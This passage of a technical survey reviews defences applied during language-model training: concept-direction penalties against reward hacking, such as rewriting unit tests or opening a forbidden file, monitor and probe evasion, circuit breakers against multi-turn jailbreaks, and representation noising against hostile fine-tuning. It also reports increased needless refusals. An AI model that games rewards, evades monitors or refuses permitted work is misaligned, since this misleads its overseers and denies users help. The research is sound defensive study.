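The example also implies that subtracting the vector during training should increase misalignment, and Drake and Eberstadt found that it did. They fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering away from a misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering with matched random vectors left the rate at or below its usual level. Each result held across three seeds.

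Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction helps when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when it is obvious, as in bad medical advice. Their experiment does not establish this for every kind of removal, because subtracting a fixed vector differs from projecting a direction out. Nadaf reports that they also tried projection at two model sizes, and that broad misalignment fell in both. A developer who confuses the two operations, or gets the sign wrong, could make the model considerably worse.

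The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM and most of the other defences were tested only under LoRA, so their results may not hold when all the weights can change.

### Side effects of preventative steering

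Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on the benchmark HarmBench:

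| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 → 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. At full strength, the models' hallucination expression was still at least 70%. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a strength of 1.25, where hallucination expression was still above 96%. MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points within any sweep, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change in refusals.

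In these runs, the side effect of the hallucination vector was mostly beneficial. Sycophancy steering gave less consistent results. For Qwen2.5-14B, success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Llama did slightly worse on HarmBench but better on XSTest. Each result comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so the smaller changes may be noise.

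The vector may have achieved part of the large improvement by preventing damage from the training data rather than by adding new protection. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded far more often after training on the hallucination data than after training on the sycophancy data. The evil vector used against emergent misalignment could affect refusals differently, but Tang and colleagues did not test it.

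## Penalizing concept directions when the reward can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a flawed reward may score an exploit higher than doing the task as intended. Penalizing a concept direction is meant to remove that incentive. EPPO and the latent-distance penalty IBL also reduce the reward by an amount computed from hidden states, but they penalize any departure from the supervised model, whereas a concept penalty targets one trait, such as shortcut-taking or sycophancy.

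### From a direction to a training signal

Developers usually start from $N$ pairs of texts that differ only in the trait. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the hidden states of the text with the trait and the text without it, the concept direction is the average difference, and an answer's score is its projection on that direction:

$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+-h_i^-),\qquad s=h\cdot d.$$

The alternative is to train a probe on the same hidden states and use its output as $s$. The simplest way to turn the score into a training signal is to subtract it from the reward:

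$$r'=r-\lambda s.$$

Advantage modification, which *From Rebound to Remedy* introduces, instead discounts the reward of suspicious answers before GRPO computes their advantages. For answer $i$ in a group, let $z_i$ be its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (or by 0.1 if the standard deviation is smaller). Then

$$r_i'=\begin{cases}r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)&\text{if }z_i>0,\\ r_i&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad A_i'=\frac{r_i'-\text{mean}(r')}{\text{sd}(r')}.$$

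An additive variant subtracts $\alpha\max(z_i,0)$ from the reward instead. In both variants, answers with below-average scores get no bonus, so the policy gains nothing by lowering the score further.

### An early penalty on sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied the subtraction formula to a reward model. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish sycophantic answers from others, and set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt.

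In the test, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive with each stated opinion than with none. The positivity gap is the difference between these two frequencies, and it is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion. Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalized one.

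Choosing the best of 32 answers is mild optimization, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 2.5, and does not train the policy. The experiment shows that a probe can correct a reward model's ranking of ordinary answers, which is much easier than withstanding hundreds of steps of policy training. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on feedback quality to later work.

### Discounting answers that rewrite the tests

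*From Rebound to Remedy* trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. The models could also rewrite the tests, but their first attempts failed because their own solutions did not pass the rewritten tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, rarely succeeded, and returned to hacking with more success. When the researchers replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still went back to hacking. Limiting the number of correct answers that counted in training brought the hacking back sooner in both models. How readily the models hack therefore seems to depend on how much reward they get from honest solutions.

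The shortcut direction came from 60 pairs of everyday sentences, none of them about code. A hacked answer scored higher on it than an honest one 97% of the time. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance.

The table compares five ways of training with the loophole open. The hack rates come from test problems with the loophole open, and Pass@1 is the share of LeetCode problems solved at the first attempt with the loophole closed. The judge penalty deducts reward when Claude 4.5 Haiku flags an answer as exploiting the evaluator. Suppression removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model writes its training answers.

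| Method | Phi: hack rate | Phi: pass@1 | Llama: hack rate | Llama: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative variant had the lowest hack rate and the highest pass@1 for both models. With the loophole closed and no intervention, Phi solved 15.2% of problems and Llama 6.8%, so the multiplicative variant recovered most of the lost ability. It also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not test the judge penalty on the Qwen3 models.

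The multiplicative penalty can make a positive reward negative, not just discount it. The main experiments used $\alpha=2$, and $\sigma(z)$ exceeds ½ whenever $z$ is positive, so the factor $1-\alpha\sigma(z)$ is negative for every answer with an above-average score. Suppose three of four answers hack for 3.5 points each, with equal scores, and the fourth is an honest failure with 0.5 points. Each hack then has $z\approx0.58$. The additive variant leaves each hack with about 2.3 points, still far more than the honest answer, while the multiplicative variant gives each about −1.0. With $\alpha=1$ the factor cannot become negative, and Phi's hack rate was 84.0%. Much of the multiplicative variant's advantage may therefore come from a bigger penalty when hacks are common.

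Honest answers with above-average scores also lose their reward, but when the researchers trained Phi with the loophole closed, the multiplicative penalty lowered pass@1 only from 15.2% to 15.0%. According to the paper, the score comes from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. That state is the same for every answer to a prompt, which would make every $z_i$ zero, so the code presumably uses states from the answers instead.

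### Expression shaping on Countdown and chess

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported more complete success in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their term "expression shaping" refers to penalties on how strongly a policy's answers express a concept. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the exact target. The model could earn full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

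They estimated the direction with a probe trained on the original model's permitted and forbidden tool calls, and separately as the difference in mean activations between correct and hacked synthetic coding answers. Each answer's score was its highest projection onto the direction at any token, standardized within a group of 32 answers. The penalty was 0.4 times this score, or less when the rewards in the group varied little.

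With ordinary GRPO, the share of answers that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalizing a random direction made no difference. Excluding from training every answer that opened the file worked in only one of three seeds. Every version of expression shaping nearly eliminated the hack within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98% by the end.

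Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models chess puzzles, with the best move in a forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with expression shaping opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the penalty used the policy's own activations, and 71% when a separate frozen model scored the text. Since none of them had trained on chess, they must have learned more than to avoid one particular file. But both tasks involve an explicitly forbidden file, so the result only shows transfer between similar tasks.

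### When single answers do not show the trait

Subtracting a score worked much less well against sycophancy in DPO. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, which abandons its answers under user pressure more often after DPO than before. A judge model rated fewer than 1% of the training pairs as sycophantic. Using the direction to penalize or remove individual examples had about the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only because the model learned less from DPO overall.

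A penalty on reliance did better. It measures how much the preference margin $m$, the quantity that DPO increases, depends on the hidden state $h$ along the sycophancy direction $v$ (scaled to length 1):

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla_h m\cdot v)\,(h\cdot v)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first factor is how sensitive the margin is to movement along $v$, and the second is how far the state already lies along $v$. The model can still represent sycophancy, but the penalty discourages training from using it to separate chosen from rejected answers. In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level and preserved the benchmark gains. Several similar measures of reliance did not work, so the result depends on this formula.

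Expression shaping also reduced harmful answers, but it considerably increased needless refusals. The researchers used a harmfulness direction, read from a frozen copy of the model, as the entire reward, so the policy was rewarded for harmlessness but not for usefulness. The harmfulness score on a jailbreak benchmark fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models tested. On safe prompts not used to choose the checkpoint, the share answered fell from 91% to 67% for Mistral-7B and from 89% to 81% for Llama-3-8B. With longer training, the answers degenerated into moralizing passages or repeated refusals.

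### Probe and judge penalties that gave little protection

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda), also from November 2026, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model rewrite the tests, using ten seeds per method. One monitor was a probe on the policy's activations, trained on data from other tasks, and the other was a judge model with 235 billion parameters. A monitor deducted a fixed penalty whenever its score passed a threshold. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. With the judge, task performance was slightly above that of the untrained model and far below that of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it was slightly below that of the untrained model.

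A calculation shows how accurate a monitor has to be before honesty pays. Suppose it correctly classifies a share $a$ of both hacks and honest attempts, and that an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$. All code compiles and earns 0.5, passing the tests earns 3, and the penalty is 3. The expected rewards are

$$\text{hack: }\;3.5-3a,\qquad\text{honest attempt: }\;0.5+3s-3(1-a),$$

and they are equal when $a=1-s/2$. When hacking broke out, the policy solved about 35% of the problems, so the monitor would need an accuracy of at least 82.5%. At 90%, hacking earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt 1.25, the figures that Wong and colleagues give. At 70%, hacking earns 1.4 and honesty 0.65.

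Real monitors did worse than their accuracy suggested. Simulated monitors, made 70% or 90% accurate by flipping correct labels at random, worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn, but with a real monitor, the policy may keep a behaviour while the probe's score for it falls.

Stronger penalties reduced hacking, but 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness. Hacking was also less common on easier problems, as the calculation predicts. Without any monitor, all runs hacked on the standard problems and 60% did on the easiest set.

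Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or dropped the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In medical conversations where the reward partly favoured agreeing with the patient, the original probe penalty had not helped, but the improved probe reduced sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points while lowering performance by 1.2 points. In a biography task where the reward favoured invented details, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

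*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier abstract on the coding and medical tasks, was more optimistic, reporting that the best interventions matched training without the loophole. The monitors tested in *Steering RL Training*, a related post from December 2025, included one with access to the true labels. The best early results may therefore be partly due to a monitor that no developer would have in practice.

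### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the outcome:

| | Advantage modification | Expression shaping | Monitor penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Rewriting the tests | Opening a forbidden file | Rewriting the tests |
| Honest success | 7–15% with the loophole closed (Phi and Llama) | 96–98% by the end of training | About 35% when hacking broke out |
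| Examples behind the direction or probe | Everyday sentences about shortcuts | The model's own tool calls, or synthetic coding hacks | Data from other tasks |
| Size of the penalty | Relative to the group | Relative to the group | Fixed, above a threshold |
| Length of training | 200 steps | About 150 updates | 400 steps |

The penalty most likely worked on Countdown because honest play could earn as much as cheating. If the break-even formula held there, a monitor would need to be only slightly better than chance once the policy had learned to play honestly. On LeetCode, honest attempts mostly failed, so the penalty had to outweigh a much larger incentive to cheat. The Countdown exploit was also a single, clearly marked action that the prompt had forbidden, which should be easier to detect than a suspicious piece of code.

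The two LeetCode studies disagree partly because they measure hacking differently. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if exploits outnumber correct answers during training. By a similar standard, the best results in *From Rebound to Remedy* for Phi (24.9% hacks, 12.0% solved) and Llama (15.1% and 5.1%) would also count as hacking, while Qwen3-4B (18.1% and 20.1%) would narrowly pass. Both studies are consistent with a penalty that considerably reduces test-rewriting but doesn't eliminate it.

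The remaining difference may come from the form of the penalty. The multiplicative variant removes more than the whole reward of an above-average hack. The fixed penalty still leaves a detected hack with the 0.5 points for compiling, and it does not affect undetected hacks. Running advantage modification for 400 steps on ten seeds would show whether its benefit lasts.

### Whether the probe stays useful

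Using a probe as a training signal makes it a less reliable monitor, and how much less depends on how the penalty was applied. Fel and colleagues tested this by running old Countdown transcripts through the trained models. The original probe had distinguished forbidden from permitted tool calls with 98% accuracy. When gradients flowed through its score, accuracy fell to 57% by update 150, although the policy had stopped opening the file. When the score was only subtracted from the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe trained on the changed activations reached 97% to 98% in every case.

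The harmfulness experiments showed the same pattern, with one seed per setting. After 50 updates with gradients through the probe, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a harmful answer above a safe one) had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a refitted probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe was used as a reward instead, it still scored 0.84 to 0.86 without refitting.

Refitting requires labelled examples, so it helps only with behaviour that developers can already recognize. The Countdown test used transcripts from the original model, so it provides little evidence of how well the probe would detect a new kind of cheating by the trained one. *From Rebound to Remedy* found that the shortcut direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. However, this was measured in models trained without the penalty, so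 it does not show that the direction stays stable when it is penalized.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of using a toxicity probe to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B. In the DPO version, the probe ranked five answers to each toxic comment, and the least and most toxic became the chosen and rejected answers, with no gradient passing through the probe. The SFT version trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's predicted toxicity to the loss, so gradients passed through the probe.

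| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of the training probe | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| SFT, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

DPO reduced toxicity from 23% with either ranking, while the SFT penalty barely changed it. The training probe lost a little accuracy under the SFT penalty and stayed accurate under DPO, consistent with the harmfulness results. However, the activations were least readable after the DPO run that used no probe, so probe accuracy can decline without training against a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking pairs with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features the probe detects.

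These results are tentative because they come from one seed, and with 100 test prompts, the 3-point difference between the SFT runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Using ten probes instead of one raised the AUC of new probes after DPO to 0.992 but did not reduce toxicity further.

### Output KL on the answer and on the prompt

Developers who can't identify the exploit in advance need a restraint that doesn't target a specific concept. An output KL penalty meets that requirement, but two studies from autumn 2026 found that it can suppress learning as well as hacking. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced hacking but also limited learning, keeping accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined a case where training without the penalty already made hacking less common. Raising the KL coefficient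 to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the original model's mix of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

One solution, used in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, is to train the policy under a task-specific prefix and penalize changes in its answers under the default prefix. This also suppressed hacking under the training prefix, where the hacking rate had reached 49.8% without a penalty.

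*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* goes further and applies its penalty only to the prompt, comparing the policy's next-token predictions with the reference model's at each position. These predictions don't affect the text, since the prompt is already written. But they come from the hidden states that the model builds while reading the task, and every token of the answer can draw on those states through attention. Keeping the predictions stable should therefore discourage changes to how the model represents the task, while leaving the policy free to write different answers.

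On three tasks of different sizes, prompt-only KL kept hack rates under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the true task was as good or better. Two further experiments suggest that task representations are part of the cause. Steering the prompt's hidden states gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering the answer's. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking to a model or reduce it.

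The swapping experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between a probe's score and hacking, because it tests whether changing the activations changes behaviour. It does not show that the KL penalty is the best way to protect the activations. A squared-distance penalty on the prompt's hidden states would be a natural comparison.

### Gradient regularization

If $J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, Ackermann and colleagues maximize

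$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

The argument has three steps. First, the penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. Second, under certain assumptions, a maximum that is flat in the weights is also flat in the answers, so similar answers receive similar rewards. Third, if true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy reward must be an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not describe a language model, and it needs a measure of distance between answers. The paper suggests the model's own hidden states as a possible measure, but the method does not use them.

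Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. The method instead takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient and measures how much the gradient changes:

$$\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla_\theta J)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

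The table compares the method with a tuned output KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came from either a program or a small judge model, and the table gives true accuracy in both cases.

| Test | No restraint | Output KL | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
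| GSM8K, program as reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, judge as reward, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge as reward, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The results with a judge as the reward are the best evidence about reward hacking. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 37.5% accuracy, learned to satisfy the judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. KL and gradient regularization both prevented this, and gradient regularization left the policy 12 points more accurate. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, its lead over KL was 17 points over three seeds, far more than the variation between seeds. The AlpacaFarm results are less independent because the same GPT model supplied the preference labels and judged the answers.

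Unlike a concept penalty, gradient regularization requires no examples of the exploit and no probe. It does not catch reward errors that are consistent across a wide range of similar answers, such as generally higher scores for flattery. The proxy reward is flat but wrong in such a region, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could even steer the policy towards it.

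## Moving harmful representations away to resist jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning

Developers use hidden-state penalties against people who deliberately seek harmful output, as well as against unintended problems such as reward hacking and emergent misalignment. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request without changing its weights. Hostile fine-tuning changes the weights, usually after the developer has published them. Circuit breakers and representation noising, both from 2024, address these two threats by changing how a model represents harmful text.

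### Circuit breakers

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the hidden states that lead to harmful text remain available once an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore train the model to represent harmful text differently. They add LoRA adapters to the model and compare its hidden states $h_\theta$ with those of a frozen original, $h_0$, on two datasets:

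$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

The circuit-breaker set supplies $x_s$, examples of harmful answers. The first term pushes their hidden states towards a right angle with the original ones, so that later layers no longer receive the input required to continue the answer. The retain set supplies $x_r$, mostly ordinary conversations, and the second term keeps their hidden states close to the original ones, much as LDIFS does. Over training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value.

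Suppose the original state for a harmful token is (3, 4). A new state of (4, −3) incurs no loss because its cosine with the original is zero. The loss is also zero for (40, −30), because cosine ignores length, and for (−3, −4), because ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss thus penalizes only states whose cosine with the original is positive, and doesn't otherwise constrain their direction or length. In practice, the norms of rerouted states often grew dramatically, although the loss doesn't reward larger norms.

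The choice of data matters because a model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the method has to change. Zou and colleagues therefore remove the request from many training examples and keep only the harmful answer. For Llama-3, they also add refusals to the retain set. Leaving the refusals out made the model more robust but less capable.

The original results, from mid-2024, were striking. Attack success is an average over nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests:

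| Model | Attack success | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, trained against one attack | 31.7% | 6.00 | – |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The main drawback was an increase in refusals, which nearly tripled for Llama. Protection also depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on one of six harm categories at a time, the model resisted requests in other categories only to the extent that they resembled the training category.

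Monitoring the model's states gave much of the benefit without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural probe on the same two datasets and stopped the answer whenever the probe flagged a token as harmful. In five of the test settings, attack success on Llama was 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of needless refusals. On Mistral, the figures were 14.3% and 11.2%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so this comparison may overstate its effectiveness.

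### What protection remained in later tests

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and their defence proved much weaker in multi-turn ones. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B on ten harmful objectives, with twenty automated multi-turn attempts at each. The attempts succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original Llama. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model scored the attempts, and its scores did not always match the researchers' own definition of success.

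Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five conversations whose outcome they had verified by hand. They trained a probe on the circuit-breaker model's hidden states for single-turn text, where it separated harmful from benign tokens with 99.9% accuracy. When they applied the probe to the harmful answers from the conversations, it flagged fewer tokens in the same answers as more of the preceding conversation was included. With the whole conversation included, most of the answers' hidden states lay closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. This helps explain the failure, since the training loss reroutes states like those in the circuit-breaker set and preserves states like those in the retain set.

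An independent benchmark from May 2026 had similar results. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against 13 kinds of attack and reported a defence success rate for each, which appears to be the share of otherwise successful attempts that the defence stopped. Circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B had a rate above 75% for most kinds of attack, but only 24% and 29% for the two hardest. The 24% was for a multi-turn attack that succeeded 68% of the time against the undefended model. If this interpretation of the rate is right, about 51% of attempts still succeeded against circuit breakers, which is close to the Microsoft result.

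One single-turn attack appears in both the original evaluation and the benchmark. Against circuit breakers on Llama, it succeeded 7.5% of the time in the original evaluation and about 9% in the benchmark. On Mistral, its success rate rose from 23% to about 43%. The Llama result held up well, but the Mistral defence looks considerably weaker than first reported, even allowing for a somewhat stronger attack in the benchmark.

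Circuit breakers add almost no computation when the model runs, while the best defence in the benchmark needs an extra pass through the model. That defence is a filter that uses the model's hidden states to detect suspicious prompts and block them before the model answers. It stopped nearly all attempts for most kinds of attack. Against the multi-turn attack, it stopped 46% of attempts on Llama, more than circuit breakers did, but only 32% on Mistral, where circuit breakers stopped 63%. Multi-turn attacks are evidently hard to stop whether a defence filters prompts using hidden states or trains the hidden states themselves.

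### Representation noising

Someone who holds the weights does not need a jailbreak, because a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that this is easy because safety training hides harmful capabilities without removing them. Their method, RepNoise, prepares the model before release with a loss of three parts:

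$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first part is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which preserves general ability. The middle part pulls the hidden states of harmful text towards random Gaussian noise. If they became pure noise, later layers would have no information to recover, as with InfoRM's bottleneck, which also uses the same target for every input. The last part subtracts the prediction loss on harmful text, so training makes such text less probable.

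Rosati and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates the difference between two distributions from samples, and compute it separately at each layer. They include the noise term because when they only lowered the probability of harmful text, mostly the last layers changed and the harmful information remained in earlier layers.

RepNoise was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning the model on harmful questions and answers, then using a classifier to score its new answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Across six of these fine-tuning attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model scored at most 0.13. A model trained with RepNoise but without its noise term scored as high as 0.77. Extra refusal training before release gave no protection. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy only from 46% to 45%, and the defended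 model learned harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

To test whether depth matters, Rosati and colleagues froze some of the 32 layers while applying the defence. The table gives harmfulness after three of the attacks:

| Layers frozen during the defence | Mild attack | More examples | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
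| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence clearly depends on changing the early layers. When those layers were frozen, the model was even more vulnerable to the mild attack than one with no defence. However, freezing only the last layer let harmfulness rise to 0.67, while freezing the last twelve, including that one, kept it at 0.13. This inconsistency suggests that differences between runs may be large, and the finer distinctions in the table are unreliable.

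RepNoise also depends on training with the right kind of harmful examples. An attack with harmful questions from a different dataset could break the defence, and training on harmful questions did not protect against later training on toxic text. Stronger attacks also succeeded. The defence did hold when Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories from the same dataset, such as violence and crime. Harmfulness in those categories stayed at or below 0.14 after the attack.

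RepNoise did not protect against jailbreaks, though it did not make them easier either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more generally, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another.

### Continued training

A developer applies a defence once, but whoever holds the weights decides how long to train them. The penalty no longer applies after release, so later training can undo whatever it achieved. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how much this matters in a study from May 2026. They first sorted fifteen defences by aim. Twelve try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process. A second classification concerns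 the training loss:

| What the loss protects | Examples | Tested with longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour under small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | All three |
| Lack of harmful information in the activations | RepNoise | None |
| Good results after a short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | Booster, CTRAP |
| A link between learning harm and losing general ability | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

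Zloczower and colleagues applied each of the six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then ran the same hostile fine-tuning on every model for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs, plus undefended runs for comparison. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and 600 questions from four standard tests measured general ability.

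Harmfulness rose between release and the end in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. For Llama-2 with Vaccine, which trains the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model's general ability also improved.

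The 72 failures varied in severity, since any increase in harmfulness counted as a failure and the smallest was 0.022. VAA, which trains for safety under small weight changes, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model was much less capable from the start, answering 42.5% of the questions correctly against 66.4% for the undefended one. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.241 with VAA, but accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is close to guessing on mostly four-option questions, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

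Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning but do not prevent it. The delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Each run used a single seed, but random variation can hardly explain why harmfulness increased in every run.

The study provides less evidence on hidden-state penalties. Of the six defences, only Vaccine works on activations, and it perturbs them during training rather than penalizing them. The study surveys RepNoise but does not test it. However, Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which changes as minor as a new random seed or different training software overturned the original conclusions about RepNoise. The return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM is also relevant because it happened while the penalty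 was still active.

### Keeping safety training away from capabilities

Safety training can itself damage a model, and several researchers have tried to prevent this by keeping the safety changes orthogonal to whatever supports general ability. This is a different use of orthogonality from ODIN's, which separates two reward heads. It also mostly concerns weights and gradients:

| Work | What it constrains or measures |
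|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, RepNoise | Constrain activations |
| Orthogonal gradient projection | Constrains gradients |
| Low-rank safety updates | Constrain the rank of the weight change; orthogonality is measured afterwards |
| Safety-subspace study | Measures weight changes and activations |

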